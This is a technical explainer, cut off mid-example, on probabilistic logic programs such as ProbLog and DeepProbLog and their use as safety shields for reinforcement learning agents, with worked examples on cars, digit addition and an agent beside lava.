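# Probabilistic logic programs as safety constraints for learning agents

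## Rules with probabilities, and agents that learn

A probabilistic logic program is a set of if-then rules over facts, some of which hold only with a stated probability. A computer can use the program to calculate how likely other statements are, such as that a car will not crash if it accelerates now. Languages for writing these programs date from the 1990s and were first used in statistical modelling and the analysis of biological networks. Machine learning researchers have since used the programs as safety constraints for agents, meaning software or robots that choose actions and learn from the results. A person writes down what counts as safe, and the agent's sensors supply the probabilities. The result of the calculation then changes which actions the agent takes, how it learns, or both.

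Two older fields meet in this work, logic programming and reinforcement learning, and each has its own vocabulary.

### Facts, rules and queries

A logic program is a list of facts and rules. A small one about a car might read:

```
obstacle(front).
obstacle(right).
leads_to(accelerate, front).
leads_to(turn_left, left).
leads_to(turn_right, right).
blocked(A) :- leads_to(A, D), obstacle(D).
```

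The first five lines are facts. Each is an atom, which consists of a predicate, such as `obstacle`, and the objects it applies to. The last line is a rule, in which `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The part to the left of `:-` is the rule's head, and the part to the right is its body. `A` and `D` are variables, which by convention begin with a capital letter, and the rule holds for any objects that replace them. The rule means that an action is blocked if it leads in some direction and there is an obstacle in that direction.

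A user queries the program, for example with `blocked(accelerate)`. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, works backwards from the query. It finds a rule whose head matches the query, then tries to prove each part of the rule's body. In this case, it finds that accelerating leads to `front` and that the facts include an obstacle in front, so the query succeeds. A query can also contain a variable, as in `blocked(X)`, which returns both `accelerate` and `turn_right`.

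The query `blocked(turn_left)` fails because no fact or rule yields an obstacle on the left, so `not(blocked(turn_left))` succeeds. Prolog counts a statement as false when the program cannot derive it, a convention called negation as failure.

Ordinary logic does not share this convention. *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* (Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with the single rule "a if b". In ordinary first-order logic, the rule allows three cases: both a and b are false, only a is true, or both are true. A logic program consisting of the same rule has only one model, in which both are false, because nothing in the program makes b true. The convention saves the programmer from listing everything that is false, but it also means that a hazard nobody wrote down counts as absent.

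Negation can also leave atoms without a truth value. With the rules "go if not yield" and "yield if not go", neither atom can get a truth value before the other has one. Fierens and colleagues therefore accept a program as valid only if every choice of basic facts determines whether each atom is true or false.

### Putting numbers on facts

In 2007 De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen, in *ProbLog*, introduced the language that most of the work on safety constraints uses. ProbLog is Prolog with probabilities. In the original description each line of a program carries the probability that it belongs to a randomly sampled program, and the probability of a query is the chance that the query succeeds in such a sample. Later accounts put the numbers on the facts and leave the rules alone. A probabilistic fact looks like this:

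```
0.8::obstacle(front).
```

It is true with probability 0.8 and false with probability 0.2, independently of all other probabilistic facts.

The documentation of ProbLog has a program with two coins, one fair and one biased, that is about as small as an example can be:

```
0.5::heads1.
0.6::heads2.
someHeads :- heads1.
someHeads :- heads2.
```

How likely is `someHeads`? Adding the two numbers gives 1.1, which cannot be a probability. The mistake is to count the case of two heads twice. The correct procedure goes through possible worlds. A possible world is one complete assignment of true or false to all the probabilistic facts, and since the facts are independent, its probability is a product:

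$$P(w)=\prod_{f_i\ \text{true in}\ w} p_i\ \times \prod_{f_i\ \text{false in}\ w}(1-p_i)$$

Here pᵢ is the number attached to fact fᵢ. Once a world has fixed the facts, what remains is an ordinary logic program, and the rules determine whether a query q succeeds in it. The probability of the query is the sum over the worlds in which it does:

$$P(q)=\sum_{w\,\models\, q}P(w)$$

The sign ⊨ means that q follows from the facts of w together with the rules. For the coins, the world with two heads has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the world with only the first coin showing heads has 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the world with only the second has 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. These probabilities sum to 0.8, which is what ProbLog prints.

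This definition, called the distribution semantics, predates ProbLog. *A Statistical Learning Method for Logic Programs with Distribution Semantics* (Sato, 1995) gave it in a more general form. Sato starts with any joint distribution over the facts, and the rules extend it to everything that follows from them. The facts need not be independent. In one of Sato's examples, the first fact is true with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.5, but both are true together with probability 0.1, where independence would require 0.2. ProbLog, by contrast, requires the facts to be independent.

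Rules create dependence out of independent facts, so the language can still describe a world where things tend to go wrong together. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (De Raedt and Kimmig, 2013) uses an old example about a burglar alarm. A burglary happens with probability 0.1 and an earthquake with probability 0.2, and either one sets off the alarm. Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.7 and John with probability 0.4, and whoever hears it calls. These four facts are independent, but the two calls are not, since both depend on the alarm.

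To see this one needs the third formula, for the probability of a query when some evidence e has already come in:

$$P(q\mid e)=\frac{P(q\wedge e)}{P(e)}$$

Conditioning keeps only the worlds in which the evidence holds and computes the share of their total probability that belongs to worlds where the query also holds. Mary calls with probability 0.196. Once she has called, the probability of a burglary rises from 0.1 to 0.07/0.196, or about 0.36. The probability that John calls rises from 0.112 to 0.4, because Mary's call means the alarm went off, and the only remaining uncertainty is whether John heard it. A programmer who worries that fog will blind two cameras at once can model this in the same way, by adding a fact for fog and making each camera's failure depend on it. If nobody thinks to include the fog, the program wrongly treats the failures as independent.

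A probability is defined as a sum over worlds, but listing the worlds to compute it soon becomes impractical because n probabilistic facts give 2ⁿ of them. The alarm example has 16 worlds, and a program with 40 facts has about a trillion. ProbLog instead compiles a program into a circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the same sum and its gradients. It can also estimate the probability by sampling worlds at random. In the documentation's two-coin example, 7,865 samples give an estimate of 0.792, compared with the exact value of 0.8.

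### Noisy rules and exclusive choices

ProbLog can also express uncertain effects by putting a probability in front of a rule, as in `0.9::crash :- ...`. *A Table-Based Representation for Probabilistic Logic* (2021) explains that this notation is shorthand for a rule with one extra condition in its body, a new fact that is true with probability 0.9 and appears nowhere else. Because the uncertainty is now in a fact, the formulas above apply unchanged.

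When several such rules share a head, each one is an independent cause. De Raedt and Kimmig borrow an example with two revolvers, each of which fires with probability 1/6. Someone who pulls both triggers dies with probability 1 − (5/6)² = 11/36, slightly less than the sum of 1/3, because both guns fire in some worlds. The probabilities of two separate routes to a crash combine in the same way.

The other addition is the annotated disjunction, a list of alternatives of which at most one can be true. It is the natural way to write down an agent's choice of action. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, describe a car with five options:

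```
0.1::act(nothing); 0.5::act(accelerate); 0.1::act(brake);
0.1::act(left); 0.2::act(right).
```

The semicolons make the five actions mutually exclusive. Their probabilities sum to 1, so exactly one action occurs in each world. If they summed to less, the remainder would be the probability that none occurs. Five separate probabilistic facts with the same numbers would also allow worlds in which the car accelerates and brakes at the same moment (with a total probability of 5 per cent) and worlds in which none of the five actions, including doing nothing, occurs.

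### An obstacle ahead

With these pieces one can write a first safety rule. In the example of Yang and colleagues, the car's sensors report an obstacle in front with probability 0.8. Accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. The car is safe if there is no crash. Added to the disjunction above, the program is:

```
0.8::obstacle(front).
0.9::crash :- obstacle(front), act(accelerate).
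safe :- not(crash).
```

(The original also has possible obstacles on the left and the right, which play no part when the car accelerates.)

Suppose the car accelerates. We still don't know whether there is an obstacle, or whether the hidden fact behind the 0.9 is true, meaning that accelerating would cause a crash if an obstacle were there. Each can be true or false, so there are four worlds.

| Obstacle in front | Accelerating into one would cause a crash | Probability | Outcome |
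|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | crash |
| yes | no | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | safe |
| no | yes | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | safe |
| no | no | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | safe |

The program can derive `crash` only in the first world. In the other three, the derivation fails, so `not(crash)` succeeds and `safe` holds. The probabilities of these three worlds sum to 0.08 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.28.

Yang and colleagues get the same figure from the whole program with the formula for evidence. The car accelerates and stays safe with probability 0.14, and it accelerates with probability 0.5, so the result is 0.14/0.5 = 0.28. Because of the division, the result doesn't depend on how often the car accelerates. It would still be 0.28 for a car that accelerated 90 per cent of the time, or 1 per cent. This probability is therefore a property of the action in that situation. It is called action safety, written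 P(safe|s,a) for an action a in a state s.

The 0.28 is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9. The 0.8 is the output of a perception system, typically a neural network that processes camera images, and the 0.9 is a number in a rule that somebody has to supply. If the true chance of a crash were 0.5, the correct answer would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and nothing inside the program would reveal the error. Yang and colleagues use different symbols for probabilities in the safety program and probabilities in the environment. The safety program covers only what bears on safety and is much simpler than a full model of the environment. That makes it practical to write, but it also means that every guarantee derived from it holds relative to the program.

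### Why not a list of forbidden actions?

The obvious alternative is a table that lists the actions the agent may not take in each situation. Even the car example needs 40 entries, because three possible obstacles can be present or absent in eight combinations and there are five actions. Each new yes-or-no sensor doubles the number of entries.

A logic program avoids this because its rules are about relations between objects. The rule for `blocked` near the start of this section doesn't refer to any particular action or direction. If an engineer adds a reverse gear, the program needs one more fact, that reversing leads backwards, and the rule covers the new case unchanged. The same rule can be used in another vehicle or simulator if something there supplies facts about obstacles. A person can also read the rule and object to it, which is hard to do with a table of thousands of entries.

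A table also has no natural way to represent uncertainty. In the car example, the obstacle may not be there, and even if it is, accelerating may not cause a crash. An entry for "accelerate, obstacle in front" assumes the obstacle is there and ignores the uncertainty about the crash. ProbLog represents both uncertainties as probabilities and defines how they combine.

Other formal languages could do parts of this job. Engineers who verify hardware and software often write requirements in temporal logic, which has built-in operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". It can express a requirement such as "do not enter the junction until the light is green" as a single formula. ProbLog has no such operators. De Raedt and Kimmig describe the usual substitute, which is to give every predicate an extra argument for time, so that `obstacle(front,3)` means an obstacle in front at step 3, and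 to write rules that connect one step to the next. With this approach, naive exact inference takes time that grows exponentially with the number of steps, although methods that reuse intermediate results can often avoid this growth.

Fuzzy logic also assigns statements numbers between 0 and 1, and people easily confuse it with probabilistic logic. In fuzzy logic, the number is a degree of truth, which suits vague words like "fast". A car at 60 kilometres an hour might be fast to degree 0.8, and no further information would change that. In ProbLog, an obstacle is either there or not there in each world, and 0.8 is the probability that it is there. Probability is the right reading for collisions because a car either hits an obstacle or doesn't.

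Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian network, a graph of random variables and their dependencies, could express the same safety model as a logic program. They prefer ProbLog because it makes planning problems easy to describe, is a full programming language, and gives results that can be differentiated, which a learning agent needs.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step the agent is in some state s, for example a camera image of the road. It picks an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process, which consists of the set of states, the set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) of moving from s to s′ after action a, the rewards,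 and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35 per cent of the same reward now.

The agent acts according to its policy, π(a|s), which is the probability of taking action a in state s. The annotated disjunction for the car was a policy for one state. In current systems, a neural network usually computes the policy, with the image as input and one probability per action as output. Learning aims to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards.

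In most applications of interest, the agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it cannot calculate the best policy in advance and has to learn by trying actions. Policy gradient methods, which are common, let the agent act for a while and then adjust the network so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. An untrained network chooses actions more or less at random, and a trained one must still explore by taking some actions of uncertain value, because otherwise it would never discover better ones.

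An agent of this kind causes harm while exploring, because it learns that crashing is bad by crashing. Each time the car with the policy above meets the likely obstacle, it accelerates with probability 0.5, and accelerating ends in a crash with probability 0.72. On average, it therefore crashes this way on 36 of every 100 such occasions until learning changes the policy. In a simulator, these crashes just use some computing time, but on a road, or with a robot near people, they are unacceptable. An agent trained in a simulator still has this problem, to a lesser degree, whenever reality differs from the simulation.

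A penalty for crashing does not remove the difficulty, because the agent still has to crash to learn from it. The penalty also has to be the right size. Suppose that accelerating earns one point, stopping earns nothing and a crash loses one point. Accelerating towards the obstacle then still earns more on average than stopping, so an agent that has learned its task perfectly will keep crashing. Stopping becomes the better choice only when the penalty exceeds about 1.4 points.

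### The hard shield

A more direct remedy is a shield, a component that monitors the actions an agent proposes and blocks unsafe ones before they take effect. The traditional form, called a hard shield, classifies every action in every state as either safe or unsafe. If the agent proposes an unsafe action, the shield rejects it and the agent samples from its policy again until it draws a safe one.

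Suppose that there is certainly an obstacle in front of the car and that accelerating is the only unsafe action. The shield rejects every proposal to accelerate, which had probability 0.5, so the probabilities of the other four actions double. Doing nothing, braking and turning left each go from 0.1 to 0.2, and turning right goes from 0.2 to 0.4. The car never accelerates into the obstacle, even at the start of training.

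According to Yang and colleagues, the designer of such a shield usually provides a Markov model of the environment and a temporal logic formula, and formal verification then determines which actions satisfy the formula. The guarantee is strong if the model is right, and unlike the effect of a penalty, it does not depend on what the agent has learned so far.

A hard shield relies on the assumption that someone can say in advance whether each action is safe in each state, so P(safe|s,a) must be 1 or 0. Yang and colleagues object that this is unrealistic because safety is a matter of degree and sensors are noisy, and they point out that work on shields often assumes perfect sensors. In their example, a car's sensors report an obstacle in front with probability 0.8, on the left with 0.2 and on the right with 0.5. A hard shield can use these readings only after someone rounds them to 0 or 1. With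 a cut-off of 0.5, the reading on the left becomes 0, and the shield lets the car turn left freely despite the 0.2 probability of an obstacle there.

A stricter cut-off doesn't solve the problem. If any doubt is enough to block an action, the shield will block nearly everything, because a neural network that looks for obstacles hardly ever outputs exactly zero. Any cut-off in between treats a reading just above it as a near-certainty and one just below it as a clear road. The 0.28 for accelerating becomes "unsafe", the same label given to an action with no chance of ending well. Yang and colleagues' shield keeps the number and raises or lowers the probability of each action according to how safe it is. It also passes gradients back to the networks that perceive and decide, so the agent can learn through the rules.

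## How a program is differentiated, shown on handwritten digits

An agent can learn through rules only if a computer can calculate how a small change in a network's output changes the probability of a query. In the standard demonstration, which is unrelated to safety, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (*DeepProbLog*, 2018) trained a network to read handwritten digits without ever telling it which digit an image showed. Each training example is a pair of images from MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, labelled only with the sum of the two digits. If the images show a 3 and a 5, the label is 8, which also fits 4 + 4, 0 + 8 and six other pairs.

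Safety data often has the same gap. A log may record that a car crashed without recording what was on the road. If the rules connect obstacles to crashes, we can still use the log to train the obstacle detector.

### Neural predicates

DeepProbLog is ProbLog with one addition, the neural predicate, whose probabilities are the outputs of a neural network. The whole program for digit addition has two lines:

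```
nn(m_digit, [Image], Value, [0,1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9]) :: digit(Image, Value).
addition(A, B, Sum) :- digit(A, V), digit(B, W), Sum is V + W.
```

The first line specifies a network, `m_digit`, its input, `Image`, and the ten values it can output. For each image, the line stands for an annotated disjunction with ten alternatives, and the network supplies their probabilities. The network's last step is a softmax, which turns arbitrary scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, so the disjunction is always valid. The second line is ordinary Prolog, where `is` does arithmetic.

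Once the network has produced its probabilities, the program is an ordinary ProbLog program with the usual semantics. A network with a yes-or-no output can supply a single probabilistic fact in the same way, such as the car's `obstacle(front)`.

### From program to circuit

Suppose the label is 1, so the query is `addition(a,b,1)` for two images `a` and `b`. ProbLog begins with grounding, which replaces the variables in the rules with actual objects and keeps only what the query can use. Digits from 2 upwards can't be part of a sum of 1, so two rules remain:

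```
addition(a,b,1) :- digit(a,0), digit(b,1).
addition(a,b,1) :- digit(a,1), digit(b,0).
```

The network now runs on both images and fills in the probabilities. ProbLog then rewrites the ground rules as a Boolean formula that is true when image `a` is 0 and `b` is 1, or `a` is 1 and `b` is 0. The probability of the query is the formula's weighted model count, which is the sum of the probabilities of all true/false assignments that satisfy the formula. This is the sum over possible worlds, restated for formulas.

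A query's probability can be computed from its proofs instead of from worlds, by multiplying the probabilities within each proof and adding the results, but this is only correct if no two proofs can hold together. Each of the two rules above is one way to prove the query. Adding works for these two proofs because an image can't show both a 0 and a 1. When proofs can hold together, adding repeats the mistake from the two coins. For two independent causes with probability 0.5 each, it gives 1 instead of 0.75. Safety programs often have such overlapping proofs, since a car can have several reasons to crash at the same moment.

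Knowledge compilation fixes this by rewriting the formula so that adding and multiplying give the right probability. In the rewritten formula, the alternatives under every "or" must be mutually exclusive, and the parts under every "and" must share no variables. "Cause 1 or cause 2" becomes "cause 1, or else cause 2 without cause 1", which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019), a longer account of the language, goes through the steps with the burglar alarm, this time with a probability of 0.5 that Mary hears it. The compiled version computes the correct probability, 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14. Adding the probabilities of the two proofs, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 through the earthquake and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 through the burglary, would give 0.15.

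After compilation, ProbLog builds an arithmetic circuit by replacing every "or" with addition and every "and" with multiplication, and putting the probabilities at the leaves.

### A gradient by hand

Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024), in *KLay*, use a version of the task small enough to do on paper, in which every image shows either a 0 or a 1. Let p be the probability that image `a` is a 1, and q the probability that image `b` is a 1. Then:

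$$P(\text{sum}=0)=(1-p)(1-q)$$
$$P(\text{sum}=1)=p(1-q)+(1-p)q$$
$$P(\text{sum}=2)=pq$$

If the network outputs p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, the sums 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.14, 0.62 and 0.24. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct sum's probability, so for a label of 1 it is −ln 0.62 = 0.478. The loss would be zero if the correct sum had probability 1.

The derivatives of P(sum = 1) are:

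$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial p}=1-2q=0.4 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial q}=1-2p=-0.6$$

The 0.4 means that raising p makes the right sum more likely, so training pushes the network towards reading image `a` as a 1. The −0.6 means that raising q makes the right sum less likely, so training pushes the network towards reading `b` as a 0 rather than a 1. Both corrections come from the rule of addition, since neither image had a label.

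Each derivative depends only on the reading of the other image. Image `b` gets the larger correction because the network reads `a` more confidently. If q were exactly 0.5, image `a` would get no correction from this example. A network that starts with every probability near 0.5 therefore learns little from pairs that sum to 1. It first learns from pairs that sum to 0 or 2, because those labels determine both digits.

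ProbLog computes a probability and its derivatives together as it evaluates the circuit, without deriving these formulas symbolically. At an addition it adds the probabilities and adds the derivatives, and at a multiplication it multiplies the probabilities and applies the product rule to the derivatives.

| Part of the circuit | Probability | Derivative for p | Derivative for q |
|---|---|---|---|
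| p(1 − q) | 0.56 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| (1 − p)q | 0.06 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| their sum | 0.62 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The chain rule does the rest. For any weight θ inside the network, with p₁, p₂ and so on as the network's outputs:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P}\sum_i\frac{\partial P}{\partial p_i}\,\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial\theta}$$

The first factor is −1/0.62, or about −1.61. The middle factor comes from the circuit, and the last comes from backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's gradients. Because the same network reads both images, the corrections from the two images are added together when its weights are updated. None of this requires the logic program to have access to the weights or the network to have access to the rules.

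The car's safety program is differentiated the same way. If the sensors report an obstacle with probability o, accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.9o, and the derivative with respect to o is −0.9. Training on a record of the car accelerating without a crash would lower the network's estimated probability of an obstacle in that image, and training on a record of a crash would raise it.

### What the network learns

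Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a conventional image network that receives both pictures and picks one of the 19 possible sums. With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog got 97.2 per cent of the sums right and the conventional network 93.5 per cent. With 3,000 pairs the figures were 92.2 and 78.3 per cent, and with 300 pairs 67.2 and 23.6 per cent. The conventional network has to learn roughly 100 combinations of digits, while the neural predicate has to learn only ten digits. But at 300 pairs, DeepProbLog's accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between runs, so the rule did not reliably make up for the lack of data.

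Because the network learns to recognise digits rather than sums, other programs can use it. Manhaeve and colleagues put the network trained on single digits, without further training, into a program that adds two-digit numbers. It got 93.4 per cent right. A network trained within the two-digit program got 95.2 per cent, and a conventional network got 60.9 per cent.

The probabilities in the rules can also be learned. In another experiment, Manhaeve and colleagues replaced some of the labels with random sums and added a rule under which each label is noise with some unknown probability. With 80 per cent of the labels replaced, DeepProbLog with this rule reached 73.2 per cent accuracy, against 46.4 per cent without it and 8.8 per cent for the conventional network. The program with the rule also estimated the share of noise at 0.803. In principle, the 0.9 in the car's crash rule could be learned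 in the same way, given records of what happened after the car accelerated towards obstacles.

Under such indirect supervision, a network can sometimes satisfy all the rules while giving their symbols unintended meanings, a failure called a reasoning shortcut.

### The same quantity as a penalty

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, use the probability of a formula differently. They begin with a network that already has a task and a loss of its own, and with a constraint α that its outputs should satisfy. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that α holds if each output xᵢ is independently true with the probability pᵢ that the network gives it:

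$$L(\alpha,p)=-\log\sum_{x\,\models\,\alpha}\ \prod_{x_i\ \text{true}}p_i\prod_{x_i\ \text{false}}(1-p_i)$$

The sum is a weighted model count, so the same circuits compute it. A typical constraint requires that exactly one class apply to an image. With two classes, this is the same formula as "the sum is 1". A network that outputs 0.8 for one class and 0.3 for the other receives a penalty of 0.478. The gradient raises the 0.8 and lowers the 0.3.

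This calculation uses no labels, so a trainer can apply the penalty to unlabelled images. Xu and colleagues added the penalty to the loss of standard networks and got results at or near the best of the time on three partly labelled image collections.

The semantic loss takes only propositional formulas, which have no variables, whereas DeepProbLog accepts general rules (*A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, 2024). Without variables, "exactly one class applies" is still easy to write out for ten classes, but a rule about any obstacle in any direction needs a new formula for every situation.

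A more serious limit for safety is that the penalty has no effect after training. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) distinguish between encouraging a model to comply with a requirement and enforcing it. A penalty only encourages compliance. Training weighs the penalty against other goals, and nothing guarantees that the next output will satisfy the constraint.

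### What exact inference costs

Weighted model counting is #P-hard. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, and no known algorithm solves every problem in #P quickly. Compilation does not remove this difficulty. Evaluating a compiled circuit takes time proportional to its size, but in the worst case that size grows exponentially with the size of the formula.

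Compiling is worthwhile when the same circuit can be used many times. Single-digit addition needs only 19 circuits, one for each possible sum, because different images change only the numbers at the bottom of a circuit. Manhaeve and colleagues stored the circuits for reuse. They measured about 0.01 seconds per example for grounding and compiling, and 0.002 seconds for running the network and the circuit.

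The circuits grow quickly as the numbers get longer. In tests by Maene and colleagues, they had 776 nodes for one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two-digit numbers and 1,015,867 for three-digit numbers. The circuit for a safety program that looks several moves ahead grows in a similar way, because each further move adds its own copies of the facts.

Maene and colleagues' KLay makes the evaluation faster. Earlier programs visited the nodes of a circuit one at a time, which wastes a graphics processor's ability to do thousands of operations at once. KLay sorts the nodes into layers so that each layer depends only on the one below, merges identical parts and computes each layer in parallel. One pass over the digit-addition training data took 242 seconds in DeepProbLog and 1.3 seconds with KLay. Another test used a circuit with 1.1 million nodes, from a benchmark on finding the shortest path across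 a map from the game Warcraft. Computing its output and gradients took 11.5 seconds node by node on an ordinary processor and 1.6 milliseconds with KLay on a graphics processor. The results are still exact, but the circuit has to be compiled first, and KLay doesn't make that easier.

*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) avoids building the complete formula or circuit. It fills in the unknown values one at a time. After each step it calls a procedure, the oracle, to check whether the values so far guarantee the desired result, rule it out, or leave it undecided. The search continues only if the result is undecided. Suppose two two-digit numbers should add up to 63. Their last digits must then sum to 3 or 13, which is true of only 10 of the 100 possible pairs. An oracle that checks the last digits first can discard the other 90 pairs without using the other two images.

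The search can also stop early and still bound the true probability. The total probability of the cases already known to give the result is a lower bound, and one minus the total for the cases known not to give it is an upper bound. For a safety constraint, these bounds are better than an estimate of unknown quality, because a cautious designer can act on the lower one.

Valentin and colleagues compared the methods on adding two numbers of various lengths. The table gives the reasoning time per training example and the share of correct sums. A-NeSI trains a second neural network to imitate the inference.

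| Method | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.478 s, 91.0% | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| DPNL, exact | 0.030 s, 91.0% | 0.478 s, 87.4% | 6.13 s, 83.2% | timed out |
| DPNL, stopped early | 0.006 s, 91.2% | 0.027 s, 86.4% | 0.265 s, 82.7% | 1.94 s, 72.3% |
| A-NeSI | 0.021 s, 89.5% | 0.022 s, 77.1% | 0.027 s, 65.8% | 0.035 s, 70.2% |

Exact DPNL is 16 times as fast as DeepProbLog on two-digit numbers, but each further digit multiplies its time by 13 to 16. The exponential growth is still there and just starts to hurt later. A-NeSI hardly slows down at all. Its lower accuracy partly reflects the short training that Valentin and colleagues gave all methods, and its developers reported 92.6 per cent on four-digit numbers after much longer training. (The eight-digit runs were also longer, which is why A-NeSI does better there than on four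 digits.)

Sampling is the other common way to avoid exact inference. The program draws a reading for each image from the network's probabilities, checks whether the readings give the right sum, and makes the successful ones more likely. In the two-valued example, 62 of 100 draws succeed on average, so the network gets plenty of feedback. With two four-digit numbers, a network that guesses each digit at random would get the right sum at most once in 10,000 draws on average.

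Sampling does well when there are few possibilities. In one test by Valentin and colleagues, the task is to identify a plant's species from three features of a leaf, with 120 possible combinations. REINFORCE, a basic sampling method, reached 79.6 per cent in about seven minutes. Exact DPNL reached 80.8 per cent in ten minutes, and DeepProbLog reached only 43.3 per cent in over an hour.

### Rules without derivatives

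Adding two digits is not differentiable, because there is no digit slightly larger than 3 to try in its place. Only the probability of the answer needs a derivative, and that is always a sum of products of the network's outputs, however the rules themselves work. Marra and colleagues list the belief that the symbolic part must be differentiable among the misconceptions about this field. DPNL's oracle can therefore be any program that gives correct answers. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) describes how to construct an oracle for DeepProbLog programs whose rules contain no negation. The car's rule `safe :- not(crash)` does contain negation, but one can compute the probability of `crash` and subtract it from 1.

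*EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) uses the rules to work out labels for the individual images, then trains the network on them with ordinary supervised training, so it needs no derivatives of the inference. In the two-valued example, the network gives image `a` a probability of 0.8 of being a 1, and image `b` a probability of 0.3. Given that the sum is 1, the formula for evidence raises the probability for `a` to 0.56/0.62 = 0.903 and lowers the probability for `b` to 0.06/0.62 = 0.097. The network then trains with these two values as its labels.

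Seibt and colleagues prove that with exact inference this gives the same gradients as differentiating through the rules. In the example, suppose the network computes each probability by applying a sigmoid to a single score. When the network trains towards a target probability, the gradient of the loss with respect to that score is the current probability minus the target, which is −0.103 for `a` and 0.203 for `b`. Differentiating through the circuit gives the same values, −(0.4/0.62) × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.103 for `a` and (0.6/0.62) × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.203 for `b`.

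This makes it possible to use any inference software, including software not designed for training networks. Seibt and colleagues added 100-digit numbers using belief propagation, an algorithm that passes partial results between neighbouring variables. The algorithm is exact for this task because only the carry connects one column to the next. Hardness results describe the worst case, and a problem with 200 unknown digits can be easy if the digits depend on each other in a simple chain. Training took 8.5 minutes and used 35.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 36.3 minutes and 90.6 gigabytes when gradients had to pass back through the algorithm. A sampling method called EXAL took 372 minutes.

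All three got only 7 to 12 per cent of the sums right. The scores are low because a sum is correct only if the network reads practically all 200 digits correctly, which even a network with 99 per cent accuracy on single digits does only about 13 per cent of the time.

The quality of the labels depends on the inference that produces them. When Seibt and colleagues trained on the single most probable reading instead of the probabilities, accuracy on four-digit numbers fell from 92.5 to 33.4 per cent. On 9×9 Sudoku grids, where every cell depends on many others, belief propagation is no longer exact, and training failed completely.

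### Changing the outputs instead

All these methods compute or estimate a probability and use it for training. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a layer that comes after the network and alters its outputs until they satisfy the constraints. In one example, the constraint requires a shape to be yellow, but the network gives yellow a probability of 0.3, a second colour 0.5 and a third 0.2. The layer raises yellow to 0.405, lowers the second colour to 0.395 and leaves the third unchanged. This small change makes yellow the top choice.

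With several variables, the layer sets them one at a time. Beforehand, a compilation step works out which values leave at least one permitted way to set the remaining variables, so the layer can always finish. The computation this step needs grows exponentially with the number of earlier variables that constrain a later one, directly or through others. If compilation succeeds, the top choices are guaranteed to satisfy the constraints for every input.

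Konathala and colleagues tested this on Warcraft maps with a network that outputs the path itself. On maps of 30×30 cells, all of CASPER's paths were valid, meaning connected and ending at the goal. The approximate methods that finished produced valid paths less than 7 per cent of the time, and the other exact methods ran out of time. However, guaranteeing that an output obeys the rules does little to ensure its quality, and only 12.1 per cent of CASPER's paths were minimum-cost.

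On 12×12 maps, the plain network found the lowest-weight path in 59.7 per cent of cases. Training with the layer and then removing it gave 57.8 per cent. Adding the layer to an already trained network gave 78.3 per cent, almost as much as using it throughout (78.7 per cent). Nearly all the benefit came from enforcing the rules when the path is chosen, which a penalty in training can't do.

CASPER also scales to sums of 1,024 digits, but Konathala and colleagues used full supervision to train it for the arithmetic tests, whereas the original problem was to learn digits from sums alone. Its guarantee concerns the most probable value of each variable. If a camera puts the probability of an obstacle at 0.4, the most probable value is "no obstacle", so a rule against driving into obstacles doesn't stop the agent. The hard shield has the same rounding problem. To treat a probability of 0.4 differently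 from one of 0.01, an agent needs the probability that an action is safe, which still requires inference over the possible worlds.

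## How a shield reweights actions, shown on an agent beside lava

Yang and colleagues multiply the base policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescale the results so that they sum to 1. They don't have the agent always take the safest action, because a car driven that way would mostly brake.

In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Debot, Venturato and colleagues (2025) apply this shield to MiniHack, a toolkit for building small game worlds from parts of NetHack, an old computer game about exploring a dungeon. In their main example, an agent can move left, right, up or down, and there may be lava next to it, which is fatal to step into.

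### One program, three queries

In ProbLog the example looks like this:

```
% Policy
0.1::act(left); 0.7::act(right); 0.0::act(up); 0.2::act(down).

% Sensors
0.1::lava(left).  0.9::lava(right).
0.0::lava(up).    0.0::lava(down).

% Safety rules
unsafe :- lava(D), act(D).
safe :- not(unsafe).
```

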